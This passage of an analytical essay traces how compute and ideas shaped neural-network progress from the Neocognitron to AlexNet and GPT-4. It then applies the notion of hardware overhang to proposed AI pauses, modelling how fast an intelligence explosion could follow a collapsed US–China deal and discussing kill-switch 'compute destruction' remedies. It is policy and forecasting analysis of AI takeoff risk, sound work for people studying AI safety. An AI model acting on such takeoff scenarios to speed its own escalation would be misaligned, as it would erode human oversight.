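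After these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He concluded that further large gains would need a bigger network, and that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer to make progress. His experiment may overstate what ideas alone could have done at the time, because he already knew which ones worked. Researchers developed dropout and the newer training procedures in the 2010s by running many experiments on far larger networks than anyone could train in 1989.

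### Ideas

By contrast, a thought experiment about language models suggests that missing ideas can cause more delay than missing compute. If researchers in 2008 had received complete instructions for building GPT-J, a 2021 language model with six billion weights, they could have had it working within a year by wiring together enough GPUs or ordering special chips. If they had received modern computers without the instructions, they might have taken many years to get as far, because devising experiments, programming them and interpreting the results takes longer than running them.

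The arithmetic supports the first half of this. Training GPT-J on about 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) took roughly 1.5 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP). Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, could do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so the same training would have been possible but extravagant, taking around five and a half months at full speed.

For convolutional networks, the result depends on the year. Instructions for AlexNet would have been useless to LeCun in 1989, but useful in 1997 to somebody with ASCI Red and a million labelled photographs. The second half of the thought experiment holds up less well for vision, because something close to it happened in 2011, when IDSIA's group won its contests by running old ideas on GPUs, though on easier images than AlexNet's.

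The main obstacle therefore seems to have changed over the 32 years. Until the late 1980s it was the training method, since the zip-code network was smaller than the Neocognitron. In the 1990s it was the lack of affordable compute, although large image collections were also missing. By 2010 both the images and the graphics cards were available, and the approach needed about two more years of work by people who believed in it.

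### Whether better methods depend on compute

Ideas and compute may not be as separate as this division implies, since researchers may need large computers to find good methods or to recognise them. EfficientNet, for example, was designed using a program that searched through many possible networks, and the 44-fold saving counts only the final training run, not this search.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small modern network and measured how much extra compute it then needed. At that scale, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested.

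Gundlach and colleagues compared two network designs at several sizes: the LSTM, which was standard for text until about 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a several-hundredfold reduction in compute from this one change. They conclude that a shortage of compute can stop researchers from discovering a better method as well as from using it, because the method may look unimpressive in a small test.

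In 1998, convolutional networks only matched their best rival on small images of digits, but in 2012 they won easily on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because the task had changed as well as the scale. Still, a sensible observer in 1998 could not have predicted the 2012 result from the earlier one.

The finding about transformers is less certain than it looks from the numbers. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. He also thinks, largely based on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data.

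*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers some support for this. Patel and Han trained small language models on every combination of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. But they warn against concluding that methods mattered less. Much of the work on methods went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, and small runs cannot show that benefit.

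The question has become practical because AI companies want to automate their own research. If good methods come mainly from thinking, a large number of AI systems doing research could improve AI quickly on existing computers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that each doubling of total research effort has brought between one and four doublings in what software can do with given hardware. But hardware was growing at the same time, and researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale. For fixed hardware, they lower the estimate to between half a doubling and two. If the figure is below one, progress would slow down even if AI did all the research.

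They also give reasons why fixed hardware might matter less. More efficient methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can sometimes predict the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. They suggest checking whether growing hardware made past advances possible. It did for the convolutional network, at least in the step from recognizing digits to recognizing photographs.

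*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test that gave two AI models a fixed budget of 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, mostly by reusing older techniques, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. For these models, at least, thousands of dollars' worth of computing did not make up for the lack of a good idea. Newer models that had probably seen the published method did better but still did not match it, so knowing the idea may not have been enough either.

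## What the case shows about hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when computers are far ahead of the AI programs that use them. A new method, or the end of a ban, could then bring a large advance before anyone builds more machines. AlexNet can look like an example, because it won with an old design on graphics cards made for video games. Whether it counts depends on the definition, since writers use "overhang" for at least three situations.

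### Three meanings

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Many copies of the first such system would then soon be running. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems start out rare.

This definition is about running a system, which takes far less computing than training it. Training AlexNet used as much arithmetic as classifying about 320 million pictures. The two cards that trained it in five to six days could then have classified nearly 700 pictures a second, and anyone with a similar card could have run a copy. By this definition there was an overhang for image classifiers in 2012, although AI Impacts has in mind human-level AI, which would change much more than a program that labels photographs.

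For most of the period since 1980, however, the hardware lagged behind the ideas. The design already existed, as did a good way to train it from 1989, but the hardware they needed was not yet affordable.

Other people use "overhang" to mean that a new algorithm suddenly lets a small existing computer do a task that seemed to need a huge one. Backpropagation came closest to this, because it trained a network smaller than the Neocognitron to read digits well, though the training took far more arithmetic. AlexNet is a poor example, because it needed much more compute than earlier networks, and the methods that matched its accuracy with less came later.

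In debates about pausing AI, "overhang" usually means that developers could quickly make their largest training runs much bigger, but a law or a lack of interest has held them back. The years just before 2012 fit this meaning best.

### Cheap graphics cards before 2012

For about five years after Nvidia announced CUDA, most computer-vision researchers ignored graphics cards. A rough calculation shows how much computing power they left unused. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covers more than 120 notable systems and finds that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, close to the rate at which chips improved. If convolutional networks had kept to that rate after LeNet-5 in 1998, a network in 2012 would have used

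$$2.8\times10^{12}\times2^{168/20}\approx 9.5\times10^{14}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

AlexNet used about 500 times as much, on two cards that a student could afford.

*Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft by the pseudonymous writer Gwern for the annual newsletter *2019 News*, explains how a gap like this could build up. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive results years earlier on existing supercomputers, and those results would have justified the cost. But nobody was going to pay for the many failed prototypes they would first have had to run on the same supercomputers to find those techniques.

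The approach also looked bad while computers were slow. With little compute and data, a researcher does best by building prior knowledge into the program. General methods that improve with scale do worst under these conditions, so they attract little money and few people, and they continue to look useless. Hardware keeps getting cheaper, but hardly anyone tries the neglected methods on it. Gwern writes that such an approach is "doomed to success" by the time a single GPU is enough to find the right techniques and set records.

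Gwern doubts that having the ideas earlier would have helped much. Introducing convolutions in the 1970s instead of around 1990 would have sped up progress "only a little", and in the 1950s there would have been almost nothing to train with backpropagation.

The Neocognitron comes close to testing the claim about convolutions. It used the same idea ten years before Gwern's date, and the idea did make little difference at first. Gwern blames a lack of compute, but for reading digits the training method was probably the greater obstacle. If Fukushima had used backpropagation in 1980, good digit readers might have arrived several years earlier. Gwern's explanation is stronger for photographs, which needed far more compute.

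The evidence for neglect is strongest after 2000. Even LeCun's group used less compute on the NORB photographs in 2004 than on LeNet-5 in 1998, and a shortage of hardware can't explain that. Still, the neglect was reasonable at first, given the networks' mixed results in the 1990s.

### The largest possible training run in 2012

Krizhevsky's team could have used many more cards if somebody had paid for them. To estimate how many would have helped, Epoch AI entered the specifications of AlexNet's graphics card, the GTX 580, into a simulator of large training runs. Adding cards eventually stops helping because the cards spend more and more time waiting for data from one another. Ignoring cost, Epoch AI looked for the largest run that could finish in three months with the cards above 80% of their best sustainable utilisation.

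The answer was 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 million times AlexNet's training compute and enough, by Epoch AI's reckoning, for a model as big as GPT-4. The simulated run divides the training examples among 1,024 groups of cards. Each group splits the network's layers into 32 stages and spreads the arithmetic of each stage over 512 cards:

$$1{,}024\times32\times512\approx16.8\text{ million cards}.$$

At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion. The GPUs that actually trained GPT-4 cost about $400 million.

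Some of the inputs are guesses, including network delays and the share of its peak speed a card could reach in practice. The simulator also doesn't test whether anyone could have built such a machine. A GTX 580 draws up to 244 watts, so the cards alone would have needed about four gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Nobody in 2012 knew how to design a model like GPT-4, either.

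A proportionally smaller version of the simulated run is more realistic. In that version, $1 million would have bought about 3,300 cards, which could have done roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP in three months. That is about 40,000 times what AlexNet used, and slightly more than it took to train GPT-J, a 2021 language model. Servers, cabling and electricity would have added to the bill, but a large technology company could have afforded it. So the training overhang in 2012 was very large, at least for anyone who knew which model to train.

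### Using up the overhang, or new spending?

Training compute grew much faster once researchers took up deep networks. According to Epoch AI, it began doubling about every six months somewhere between 2010 and 2012. Epoch AI prefers the 2010 date because some networks before AlexNet already had the typical features of deep learning. Around 2015 or 2016, large companies began training systems with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other systems from the same year. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, about the same rate.

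Doubling every six months for ten years multiplies compute by about a million. At the old rate of one doubling every 20 months, compute would have grown 64-fold. The remaining factor of about 16,000 had to come mainly from larger budgets, longer training runs and chips designed for AI.

Most of this was new spending. AlexNet had already used up the 500-fold gap that built up before 2012, with graphics cards that Epoch AI prices at about $600. GPT-4's GPUs cost more than 600,000 times as much. The overhang helps to explain why the 2012 advance was so sudden and cheap, but later developers had to spend far more on chips.

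Steve Newman calls the later growth an overhang in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), but he uses the term more broadly, to mean unused potential. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and chip factories could easily switch to new designs. Huge amounts of digital text were also available for training. By May 2026, Newman writes, AI agents were using so much computing power that demand exceeded supply, and the cost of renting four-year-old chips had begun to rise sharply. He expects the overhang to run out over the next few years.

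### If AI stops and chips keep improving

According to the overhang argument against a pause, chips would continue to improve while a law or treaty stopped AI progress. When the restriction ended, developers could immediately train much larger systems, and several years of progress might arrive in a short time. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new generation of AI, and society less time to adjust to it.

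Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026, applies this argument to Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the two countries to pause AI software development just before an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. But the countries would keep adding computers, and compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

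The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 (5²) times faster and take two weeks instead of a year. In 2040, it would be about 600 (5⁴) times faster and could be over in a day.

These numbers depend heavily on the fivefold estimate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute makes research only ten times faster. On that assumption, the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and under four days in 2040, which is slower but still not reassuring.

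Gan, an economist, also models a pause that ends as planned. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in every field. Compute doubles every six months, whether or not there is a pause. After a 12-month pause at the start, a level of capability that AI would have reached in month $t_0$ arrives in month $t_p$, where

$$2^{t_p/12}=2^{t_0/12}+1.$$

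In the model, reaching the final level takes $t_0=18$ months without the pause and $t_p\approx23.2$ months with it. Once work resumes, the remaining progress takes about 11 months instead of 18. Even with uninterrupted chip progress, the extra hardware makes up only about seven of the twelve lost months.

In Gan's model, this early pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. The risk falls because AI then passes more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because people spend the year living with a system that is already dangerous.

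The probabilities are illustrative. Gan also assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger system depends on the size of the step, regardless of how quickly developers take it. The benefit depends on this assumption, which defenders of the overhang argument would reject. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the faster catch-up could cancel or reverse the benefit.

Growing compute can also undermine a pause while it is in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a country that starts six months behind the leader and secretly breaks the agreement. If it did so at the beginning, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it did so two years later, it would need only 5.7 months because it could use more compute, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond. With Gan's assumed monitoring costs, both countries would have reason to keep the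 agreement for about 19 months, whereas Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by Plan A's designers at the AI Futures Project, warns that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement dissolves. It refers to the group's remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could destroy the computing capacity the other had added since the deal, through kill switches or by having the new data centres built in third countries. That would remove much of the overhang if the deal collapsed, provided the switches worked and someone was willing to use them.

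### Looking for precedents

If pauses usually lead to rapid catch-up, the pattern should appear in other technologies. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for examples and reported the results in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* He went through several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and the other with 21 case studies of technological records. He was looking for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a regulation, and then faster growth driven by inputs that had improved during the pause.

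He found one partial match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and, apart from a new record in 1947, barely resumed until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose rapidly for two years but did not quite reach the pre-war trend before progress stopped again.

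Fibre-optic cables fit the expected curve better, with a pause followed by a full catch-up, but the pause was technical, because engineers needed three changes to work together before they could move to the next generation. Heninger left such cases out because he was studying what happens when a policy stops a technology that could otherwise have advanced. By the same rule, the history of neural networks before 2012 is no precedent for a legal pause. Nobody banned them, and researchers turned away mainly because the results were poor.

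The search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs suggest, because few technologies have been banned and then fully allowed again. Heninger also considered US alcohol prohibition, but could not find comparable production cost figures from before and after it. He concluded that a hardware overhang in AI is plausible but should not be the default expectation.

One reply on the AI Impacts blog is that AI may differ from most technologies, whose progress usually depends on research into the technology itself. That research stops during a pause, but AI progress may depend mostly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. The history of convolutional networks supports this for the step from recognizing digits to recognizing photographs. But researchers found dropout and many later improvements by experimenting on large networks, which a strict pause would prevent.

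There are also reasons to expect a slow recovery. Heninger points out that temporary bans often lead to permanent rules. US scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and allowed most of them again under strict guidelines the next year, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Investors and researchers may also move to other fields during a ban. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that impressive systems attract more researchers, so a pause leaves the field with fewer people to help it catch up.

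The pause could also slow the improvement of chips. Before 2012, gamers paid for better graphics cards regardless of what happened to neural networks. AI companies are now among the chip industry's most important customers, and a complete halt would take away much of the money for better hardware. A ban only on training larger models would have less effect, because companies would still buy chips to run their existing models. Under Plan A, governments would deliberately let compute grow throughout the pause, so falling demand would do little to limit the overhang.
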